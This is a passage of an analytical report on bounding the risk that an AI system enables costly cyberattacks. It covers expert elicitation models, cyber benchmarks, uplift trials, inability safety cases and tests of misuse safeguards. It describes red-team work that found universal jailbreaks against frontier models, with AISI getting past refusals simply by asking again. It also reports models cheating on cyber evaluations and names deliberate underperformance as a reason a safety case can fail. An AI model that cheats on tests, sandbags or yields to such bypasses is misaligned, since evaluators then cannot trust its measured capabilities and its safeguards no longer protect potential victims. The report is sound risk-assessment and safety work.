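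Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for the model of ransomware against smaller companies. That model required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, so the team used simulated experts for the other eight models. These were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five roles, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human specialist then checked their answers for implausible values.

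The team combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probability distribution depends on the quantities pointing to it. Here the benchmark score points to the number of attackers, the attempts, the steps and the damage. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Repeating this many thousands of times, which is called Monte Carlo sampling, produces a distribution of expected yearly damage.

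### What the study found

Late-2025 AI raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for OC1 phishing, where AI helps write personalised emails and research victims. AI that could solve every benchmark task raised the estimates well above the late-2025 level. The results do not show AI consistently helping either unskilled or skilled attackers more. None of the four factors accounts for most of the increase across scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

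In the other two scenarios, OC5 espionage and OC3 ransomware against large companies, the estimates fell below the baseline. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded the baseline's highest values and lowered the average. Neither explanation gives much reason to think that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

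The table shows the rough sizes involved in the scenario of ransomware against smaller companies, using the most likely value for each input. The values in the AI columns come from the simulated experts, and each total is simply the inputs multiplied together.

| | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
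| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps combined | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| All steps | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | 280 | 620 |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
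| Damage per year | $102 million | $260 million | $590 million |

Damage rises about two and a half times in the second column and nearly six times in the third, although no single input even doubles, because modest changes in several inputs multiply together.

The uncertainty is much larger than the increase. In the full simulation with late-2025 AI, the 5th and 95th percentiles are $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, a factor of about 200 apart. With AI that solves every task, they are $30 million and $2.9 billion. These distributions are so skewed that their peaks, at $103 million and $196 million, are far below the simple products in the table. A bound requires the expected number of incidents, which is a mean. The mean of a skewed distribution depends heavily on the upper end, where the experts are least sure.

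The human experts also expected much larger increases than the simulated ones for this scenario, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, by up to 70%. If the human experts are more accurate, the estimates for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

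Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest using the models for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. In the one scenario with human estimates to compare against, the results differ by a factor of 200, which is reason enough to follow that advice. The late-2025 column is also out of date, since a year later OpenAI's models were breaking into the AISI's hardest simulated network. The column for AI that solves every task may now be the better guide.

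### Where a bound needs something different

The nine models estimate expected yearly damage, while the claim about S concerns single incidents. In the ransomware scenario, yearly damage reaches $1.7 billion at the top of the range, but the victims are companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million, and each attack costs around $1 million. No single attack will pass a $1 billion threshold, however common these attacks become. In the multi-state utility scenario, by contrast, the attackers want to cut power to about a million customers and do billions of dollars of damage, so even a small chance of success could account for much of a 1% bound.

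An analyst can fix this by replacing average damage with the share of successful attacks whose damage exceeds the threshold. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss. They also expect damage per attack to have a heavy tail, which experts are unlikely to capture when asked for an average and a range around it.

The study assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards or modify an open-weight model. This assumption is cautious for an upper bound, and adding a factor for the chance of obtaining access would relax it. The count of 10 for S rests on the same assumption. The study's uplift figures still can't be used directly for S, because their baseline excludes the help attackers can already get from open-weight models.

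Multiplying averages can mislead when the inputs vary together. Suppose half of the 200 groups make 9 attempts each and gain 1.8 percentage points from S, while the other half make one attempt each and gain 0.2 points. The averages per group are still 5 attempts and 1 point, but S causes 16.4 extra incidents instead of 10 because the groups that make more attempts also gain more. The 1 point in the example must therefore be an average over attempts, not groups.

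The SaferAI models have a related weakness. They tie the factors to benchmark scores, so the factors rise together as AI improves, but at any given level of AI capability the simulation draws each of an expert's factors separately. If that expert has underestimated how much AI helps, all the factors are probably too low at once, which makes very high totals more likely than in the simulation.

### Profitable attacks attract attackers

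In the ransomware model, each attempt brings in about $10,600 in expected ransom (a 6.4% chance of success multiplied by $165,000, which already accounts for victims who refuse to pay). If AI raises the chance of success to 11%, the expected ransom rises to about $18,000. This gives existing gangs a reason to attack more often and other criminals a reason to join them. The experts in the study could raise the numbers of attackers and attempts for any reason, so their estimates may include some of this response. But the models don't link profit to the number of attacks.

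To add that link, an analyst could estimate the profit from an attempt (the chance of success times the payoff, minus the cost) and let the number of groups grow with it. AI also affects the cost. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who used more than 12,000 real incidents to choose representative attacks and then measured how much AI cuts the cost of the most expensive steps, those that take at least 10% of an attack's resources. The SaferAI team preferred to estimate probabilities, which it considers easier to apply to other kinds of risk, but cost seems at least as useful for predicting how many people will take up cybercrime.

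Factors other than profit also limit entry. The human experts pointed out that LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and that victims are more likely to pay a gang whose name they know. More attacks also attract more police attention, but police action has mixed effects on the number of groups. After an international operation disrupted LockBit in February 2024, the number of groups naming victims online rose from 43 to 68, according to figures that Murray and colleagues cite from the security company Secureworks.

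Newcomers, the groups that would attack only because of S, add disproportionately to the bound because their whole chance of success counts towards it. Suppose the analyst had overlooked 20 newcomers, each making 5 attempts with a 3% chance of success per attempt. They would cause 3 more incidents, so 10% more groups would raise the count by 30%. The 200 groups in the example include everyone S would draw in.

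### Defenders patch and adapt

The nine models hold defences fixed because Murray and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders do. Whether they are right may depend on how quickly people install updates. When a software company releases a patch, criminals can study it to find the flaw it repairs. A British government report cited in the study found that a working exploit usually spreads through criminal forums in less than a week, while 10% of devices may still lack the patch four months later. AI could give attackers more potential victims by making exploits available sooner, or fewer by helping companies install patches sooner.

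A simple way to include this is to let the added chance of success fall during the year. If the 1 percentage point that S adds were to halve every six months, it would average 0.54 points over the year, and S would cause 5.4 extra incidents instead of 10. The rate of decline would need evidence, such as records of how quickly companies closed the flaws that attackers used with earlier systems. A developer that gave S to security teams some months before general release could also argue for a lower starting value.

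The example keeps the full 10, because an upper bound should not count defences that may arrive too late. Defenders learn mainly from attacks they have seen, which helps against a gang that repeats the same method 200 times a year but much less against the worst attacks. In the multi-state utility scenario, the attackers get in through a flaw that nobody else knows about and shut down about 30 substations at once, so the damage happens before anyone can learn from the attack. The bound should include attackers' adaptation even when the evidence for it is weak, because leaving it out makes the estimate too low.

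### Scenarios missing from the list

A scenario that nobody lists adds nothing to the sum. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their nine scenarios add up to much less than total cyber risk, partly because they kept narrowing them to make the estimates more accurate. Their model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies covers about 10 of an estimated 700 ransomware affiliates. Their model for large companies covers some of the others, but neither covers, for example, affiliates who get in with stolen passwords.

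The rules for choosing scenarios add to the problem. They favour attacks with a long record, which leaves out new ones, and they exclude OC1 attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, though capable AI might make them realistic. The method would have worked poorly for such a case anyway, because the baseline number of attackers is zero and multiplying it still gives zero. The experts would have had to make up a number with no baseline to work from. The study does look for signs that AI lets attackers take on bigger targets, by pairing small and large victims for ransomware and for sabotage. It found no clear sign for ransomware and mixed results for sabotage.

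For a threshold of $1 billion, the more serious omission is that none of the nine centres on a self-spreading program or a break-in at a service that thousands of companies share. The payroll attack described earlier was a break-in of this kind, which could more plausibly cost $1 billion than an attack on one medium-sized firm.

An analyst can roughly estimate what the scenarios miss by checking how many of the largest past incidents fit none of them. If a quarter fit none, the scenarios cover about three-quarters of the historical total, and the analyst could raise a count of 10 incidents to about 13. The scenarios also must not overlap. Much of the harm from selling stolen access comes from the ransomware attack that follows, so separate models of the sale and the attack could count the same loss twice.

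Past incidents are no guide to attacks that have never happened, so the analyst can only add an allowance for them based on judgement. Even a small allowance can matter. An allowance of 0.002 billion-dollar incidents a year, or one every 500 years, would use up a fifth of the 1% bound. The example needs no allowance because it assumes that the 200 groups cover every possible scenario, which nobody could assume about a real system.

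## Estimating what the AI system adds to an attacker's chances

In the example, S raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.2% to 1.2%, where success means more than $10 million of damage. Both figures are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own. No test measures such figures directly, because researchers can't attack a thousand companies with a new model and another thousand without it. Researchers have to infer the figures from tests that resemble real attacks to varying degrees.

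### From exam questions to simulated networks

The easiest tests to run are sets of computer security questions that a program can mark automatically. They test whether a model knows how attacks work. A very low score is mildly reassuring, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model would help an attacker, who can look up most of the same facts and still be unable to use them.

In capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), the tester hides a short string of text, the flag, in a program or on a computer, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to read it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and that a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. However, each task tests only one skill and always has a solution, whereas a real attacker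 may spend days on a system without finding a way in.

Some testers use flaws from real software instead. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 vulnerabilities found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit. The leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Such tests give better evidence that a model's skills carry over to software people use, but an attacker with an exploit still needs a victim who hasn't installed the patch and a way to turn access into money or damage.

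Simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, test whether a model can link many attack steps together. AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. With so few attempts, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The range is also easier than most real targets, because the model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

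Automated scores can also be too high because models cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a tester has to read the record of each successful run before counting it.

### Trials with people, and real operations

A cyber range tests a model working alone, but uplift is how much the model helps an attacker who uses it. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people the model, withhold it from others, and compare their results.

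Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomized trial at RAND for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. They assigned 157 novices and more technical people to work with or without AI on three chains of attack tasks. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

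Most of the estimated effects on completing a whole chain were not statistically significant. Each half of the trial had fewer than 80 people, split again by skill, so only a large effect would have been detectable, and the results don't rule out a smaller one. AI helped novices mostly on the first few questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. If the same thing happens outside a trial, part of the effect of AI is to create new attackers, and an analyst should count that part under the number of attackers as well as the chance of success.

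The trial's design doesn't quite match what the example needs. Half the participants with AI had the model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards. The example keeps the two separate and assumes here that the attacker gets the help, so the trial's uplift is too low in this respect. The control groups had no AI, while real attackers without S would use another model. This makes the uplift too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

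The results also went out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. They used the publicly available Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, with simple instructions that showed no real knowledge of security. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had failed the harder ones after up to eight hours with a chatbot. The re-test had no human participants and no control group, so it does not measure uplift, but repeating the trial with these tools would almost certainly show a much larger effect on the same tasks.

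It is less clear whether novices gain most. Hack The Box, which runs hacking exercises, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest. Experienced teams gained a good deal from AI, while less-skilled teams did worse with it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The teams were not randomly assigned, so the AI teams may have differed in other ways. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), which studied people working out what compiled programs do, found that AI brought novices up to experts' level of understanding. It also found that looking for vulnerabilities was the worst use of AI, because false alarms misled people. Who gains most probably depends on the task and the tool, which is a reason to estimate uplift separately for each OC level.

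Real operations are the only evidence that includes live defenders and actual losses. They can show that an AI-assisted attack is possible, but they rarely yield a success rate, because few failed attacks become known. The absence of attacks is even harder to interpret. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its launch. The lack of a catastrophe is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is little evidence for or against a 1% bound on the probability of serious harm.

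### The inability argument

A developer could avoid most of this measurement by showing that the added chance is close to zero. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how such an argument would work. If a model can't perform the tasks that an attacker would need from it, even with no safeguards, then releasing it adds little risk. Simplified, their version has five claims:

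1. The model poses no unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack. The developer will watch for new kinds after release, and can take the model offline quickly.
2. A list of risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target, covers the known attacks that matter. In the worked case, the model must be unable to raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
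3. Two sets of CTF tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, are good substitutes for the real activity, and the pass marks reflect how well real non-experts and apprentices perform.
4. The model, or a person using it, scores below the apprentice's pass mark.
5. The testers drew out the model's full ability, and the model did not deliberately underperform.

Goemans and colleagues attach "defeaters" to these claims, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly on. A state could train the model further on a private collection of software flaws. Some attack methods are secret, so no list of methods will include them.

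The argument makes a bound easier to support, because if the model can't help attackers, it doesn't matter how many there are or how easily they get past the safeguards. For a small or old model, a developer may need no other analysis.

For a $1 billion threshold, a model's failure to help with the easiest kinds of attack is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least those kinds, reasoning that a model unable to help with them is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That works if models find the same things difficult as people do, and often they don't. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and that it easily completes others that people find hard. A model might also fail to turn a novice into an apprentice but save an OC4 team weeks of work, and the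 OC4 team is more likely to do a billion dollars of damage.

A few failures are also weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A tester would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that upper bound to 1%.

Goemans and colleagues did not attach a number to the top claim because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a quantitative threshold reliably. They acknowledge that they treat each claim as simply true or false, and suggest giving each one a probability. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 77% sure that all five hold. Even if the risk is zero when they all hold, a 1% bound on the chance of a billion-dollar incident requires that chance to be no more than about 4% when the argument fails. The developer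 would need other evidence for that 4%, which is the sort of estimate the inability argument was meant to make unnecessary.

### The argument after the results of 2026

By the spring of 2026 the argument no longer worked for the most capable models. The template requires a model to fall short of an apprentice, whom AISI defines as having one to three years' experience, and Mythos Preview was solving most tasks at the expert level. A developer could still have made narrower claims for a while. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range built around the systems that control industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. An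 inability claim based on the first result would therefore have held for only a few weeks.

OpenAI gave up the argument that GPT-6 Astra is unable to help attackers when it rated the model Critical for cybersecurity in September. That level is defined by the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems. Astra's later success against AISI's hardest simulated network makes the argument even less plausible. The case that such a model poses a low risk has to rest on safeguards and on how hard the remaining steps of an attack are.

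The effect of active defence is the main question that the published tests leave open. The consultancy Booz Allen ran 18 models against a defended network, and only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. This result suggests that defenders stop most models but not all, though Booz Allen sells cyber services and has an interest in the threat being serious. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond, but they admit that these tests would cost much more and that the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

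The 2026 results mean that the added chance can't be treated as zero, but they don't establish that it is large. A model can complete every cyber range and still rarely help a criminal do $10 million of damage, if real companies notice the intrusion or restore their files from backups.

### From a benchmark score to a probability

One way to estimate how much an AI system adds to an attacker's chances is to show experts what the model can do and ask them. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a pilot for the SaferAI models described earlier. They picked one step of one scenario, in which a criminal group has already got into a large American company by sending targeted fraudulent emails and now has to create and install malware. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI,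 an estimate made by professional forecasters in another study.

The team chose five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty, which had taken the fastest human teams from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest the group's AI could solve. They had 15 minutes per task to write down an estimate, see the others' estimates, discuss them and revise their own.

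The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range reflects a disagreement between the two groups into which the organisers had split the experts. On the hardest task, three experts in one group gave final answers of 70%, 70% and 75%, while two in the other said 38%. Members of the first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. The second group replied that CTF tasks are tidy, isolated puzzles, unlike building malware, where many problems interact. One member of the second group wrote that the discussion had shifted their focus from the task's difficulty to whether it resembled a real network.

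Some people put the added chance at 13 percentage points, while others with the same evidence put it at 45 to 50. More testing of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement. Murray and colleagues say that building more CTFs won't help, and they recommend uplift trials and tests that more closely resemble the steps of an attack.

Only seven experts in the pilot answered all the early questions, and the team excluded two of them after finding that they had misunderstood. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task, because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Cybench, the benchmark, also has little room left for higher scores. According to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Once every new model solves nearly all the tasks, the benchmark can't distinguish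 a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one.

Two of the workshop's participants, Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda of Cisco, have criticised the wider habit of inferring risk from capability tests because, they argue, the tests leave out whether attackers would adopt a model and what it would let them achieve. The SaferAI models address part of this objection by separately estimating the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. But the objection still applies within each step, as the split between the two groups shows.

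Even if AI made the malware step certain to succeed, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would rise at most fourfold. In the example, S multiplies that chance by six, so S would also have to help with another part of the attack.

### Getting the full ability out of a model

Testers can underestimate a model's capabilities by giving it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. This under-elicitation matters more for bounding risk than for ranking models, because it makes the upper bound too low.

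Computing budgets are the clearest case of tests understating what models can do. Testers usually limit how many tokens (fragments of text) a model can read and write. AISI allows 2.5 million per task when it tracks progress over time, and acknowledges that this limit understates models' abilities. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million would have recorded a success rate of zero for a model that succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at 100 million. Results were still improving at 100 million, and newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones did.

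Attackers can afford these budgets. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so an OC1 attacker with $1,000 could pay for 11 runs and an OC3 group with $1 million for nearly 12,000. A model that succeeds in only 5% of runs has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in 11 independent runs, if the target doesn't notice the failures. The example counts attempts, each aimed at one victim, and an attempt may contain many runs, so using the success rate per run would understate the risk.

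Supporting software can matter as much. For *The Offensive Frontier*, Booz Allen first tested 18 models without tools to measure what each could do alone. The resulting ranking disappeared when Booz Allen added an inexpensive program that connected the models to tools. Booz Allen therefore warns that standard benchmarks miss the models' true capacity to carry out attacks.

The claim about S covers a full year, and attackers will have better tools at the end of it than testers have at the start. A developer can repeat its tests at several budgets, check whether success is still rising at the largest one, and extrapolate. It can also check how much earlier models gained in the year after their release. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting conservative thresholds to allow for such improvements. A developer making a numerical estimate can do the equivalent by including the allowance in the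 upper end of its range, where reviewers can see it.

### What attackers would use instead

The 0.2% in the example is attackers' chance of success with whatever tools they would use if the developer had never released S. By late 2026, those tools are other AI models, including open-weight ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two open models to the closed models they most resembled. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and about as well on cyber ranges as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. These matches are the basis for the lag of four to seven months mentioned earlier. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has so few ranges. A run that cost $85 with either Opus model cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19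 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals were rare, and AISI got around them by asking again.

The lag suggests that what S adds may not last the year. If an open model matched S after six months, S would add nothing for the rest of the year. The average it adds over the year would then be half a point instead of one, and S would cause 5 extra incidents instead of 10.

Relying on this would be risky. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The example therefore keeps the alternative at 0.2% all year. A developer that wanted credit for the lag would need to run the best open model through the same tests as S, with the same budget and tools,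 and repeat the comparison as new open models appeared.

### Supporting the step from 0.2% to 1.2%

An analyst can estimate the lower figure partly from past records, but no such records exist for the higher one. At 1,000 attempts a year, the lower figure implies two successful attacks that each cause more than $10 million in damage, and the analyst can check whether insurers and security firms see about that many from groups like these.

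Measuring the difference in a single experiment would take about 1,100 attempts with S and 1,100 without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. No trial with people has come near that. Automated runs are affordable, at roughly $94,000 for 1,100 runs at the Opus price, but they would show how S performs against simulated networks, with nobody using it. Breaking the attempt into steps helps, because each step succeeds more often than the whole. The following breakdown is invented and gives the right totals:

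| Step, given success at the one before | Without S | With S |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 10% | 20% |
| Taking control before defenders respond | 10% | 20% |
| Doing more than $10 million of damage | 20% | 30% |
| Whole attempt | 0.2% | 1.2% |

About 200 attempts in each group would be enough to detect the rise from 10% to 20% in either of the first two steps. A convincing trial would give both groups the best alternative model and give one group S as well, with refusals switched off. It would recruit people who resemble attackers at each OC level, probably professional testers for the higher ones, and pit them against defenders who respond. Starting some participants inside the network would let the trial measure the second step without waiting for people to get through the first. The estimate for the last step has to come from past incidents and expert judgement, because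 nobody can run an experiment in which companies really lose $10 million.

The range should be wide even after such a trial. Experts in the Cybench pilot differed by a factor of nearly four over a single step, and the analyst also has to allow for better tools later in the year and for real defenders who differ from those in the trial. For S, the analyst takes a middle value of 0.6 percentage points and a factor of about five either way, which puts the added chance between roughly 0.1 and 3 percentage points with 90% probability. The success rate with S then lies between about 0.3% and 3.2%. The factor of five is a judgement and, like the rest of the example, is invented.

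The range is lopsided, so its average is 1 point although its middle value is 0.6. The bound depends on the average, so the example uses 1.2% rather than 0.8%. Over 1,000 attempts, the range corresponds to about 1 to 30 extra incidents above $10 million if every attacker gets help from S. A developer that had tested S only on undefended networks, or at a single computing budget, would need a wider range. The average would then also be higher, unless the developer had grounds for lowering the middle value.

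## Measuring how far safeguards reduce misuse

The invented count of 10 extra incidents a year applies if S helps with anything an attacker asks. Safeguards should lower the count, but a refusal rate doesn't show by how much. An attacker who meets a refusal can try again, open another account, buy a working bypass from someone else or give up on S. Only giving up removes the help S provides. The reduction therefore depends on how much trouble the safeguards cause attackers and how much they will put up with.

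### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build an argument from those two quantities. Their hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer cannot make an inability argument. Instead, it must show that the assistant with safeguards adds less expected harm than some threshold. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt is defined as more than two weeks' work towards causing large-scale harm.

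Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of an attempt to cause serious cyber harm. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards and obtain useful answers to these requests. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. Each red team member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

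The developer wants testers who are better than real novices at breaking safeguards, so that the curve understates the effort novices need. It hires people with a record of breaking them, pays them for success and excludes anyone who owns its shares. Testers may attempt the requests in any order and use anything a novice could find or buy.

The developer tests bans separately. Actually banning testers would waste their time, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their hours. A second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust that measurement to account for illegal methods the team can't use.

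The developer then enters the results in an "uplift model", which has seven inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Threat experts |
| D | Average damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f(t) | How attackers vary in the time they will spend | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
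| Q | Requests a novice makes per day to an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red team |

The expected damage per year is

> R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this for no assistant, using p_none, and for an unprotected assistant, using p_pre. (The paper prints p_pre in the formula for no assistant, apparently by mistake.) For the protected assistant, it shifts the second curve to the right:

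> p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who would have made r requests by day r/Q without safeguards takes E(r) days longer to reach the same chance of success with them. The assistant's uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

The input f(t), which Clymer and colleagues call "willingness to pay", describes attackers' patience. Their paper gives no values for it and refers readers to an online version of the model for its settings. An invented example shows why patience matters. Suppose an attack takes 150 days' work with no assistant and 20 days with an unprotected one. The attacker makes two requests a day, or 40 in total, and getting them all past the safeguards adds 40 days. Any attacker willing to work for 60 days therefore succeeds with the protected assistant.

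| | Days needed | Impatient attackers who last | Patient attackers who last |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 5% | 40% |
| Unprotected assistant | 20 | 55% | 95% |
| Protected assistant | 60 | 15% | 80% |

Among impatient attackers, the unprotected assistant adds 50 percentage points to the success rate and the protected one adds 10, so 20% of the added risk remains. Among patient attackers, the unprotected assistant adds 55 points and the protected one adds 40, so 73% remains, even though the red team's result is the same for both groups.

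The model also assumes that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, that the number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year, that attempts are independent, and that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. It further assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected assistant, at a fixed daily rate. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of this is false but think a developer can make every assumption conservative. The fixed number of attempts needs the most care for S because it leaves out newcomers attracted by a capable system.

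### Keeping the estimate true after release

Many more people will try to break the safeguards after release than before it. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards), and retrains its filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

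To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which someone publishes a universal jailbreak that works on practically any request. Risk rises gradually because attackers need time to finish their projects, and it passes the threshold after three months. The full safety case depends on four claims: the experts have found the only route to harm that matters, the tests and the model overestimate the risk, the developer responds within the month, and the safeguards stay in place.

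The paper's approach suits cyberattacks poorly. It isn't limited to one type of harm, but much of the supporting evidence concerns novices making pathogens, who must spend weeks on practical work between requests. One OpenAI model took about 15 hours for a typical run through AISI's hardest simulated network. A jailbreak that worked until the next daily update could therefore last for an entire intrusion, which would eliminate most of the three months of warning. A software agent also makes far more requests in a day than a person can use in a laboratory.

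Clymer and colleagues acknowledge both problems in general terms. They leave fast-moving harms as an open question and say that a representative set of requests is hard to write when there are many routes to harm. For cyber, they suggest testing a malware task that is unusually easy or close to legitimate work, reasoning that an attacker who can't get help with that probably can't get help with anything worse.

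The restriction to novices matters more for a $1 billion threshold. The novices' $30,000 limit lies between the budgets of OC2 and OC3 operations, and an OC3 group can assign someone to work full time on bypassing the safeguards.

### What testers found in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how many hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that, for certain kinds of request, the effort differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. According to the UK government, the time rose from minutes to several hours, but every system tested could still be bypassed somehow. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, attributes the improvement to companies' targeted investment rather than to more capable models. The category that took longest in his example, about five hours,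 was a narrow set of biological requests, so a developer can't use that figure for cyber misuse.

AISI needed six hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, less than a tenth of the working time in a two-week attempt. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Because a universal jailbreak is reusable, further requests take little extra effort, and E(r) hardly rises after the first one.

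GPT-5.6 followed in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the safeguards on its largest version, Sol, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than earlier ones did. That ratio is not enough to work out how much still gets through, which would be half if the old safeguards stopped 5% of such activity but only 1% if they stopped 9.9%. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to the security vendor Penligent's account of the system card, AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones reported to it, and AISI expected further work to find similar ones.

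An independent test of the same model gave a much better result. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For cyber, the estimate was $24 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one with these attacks would cost more than $14,000.

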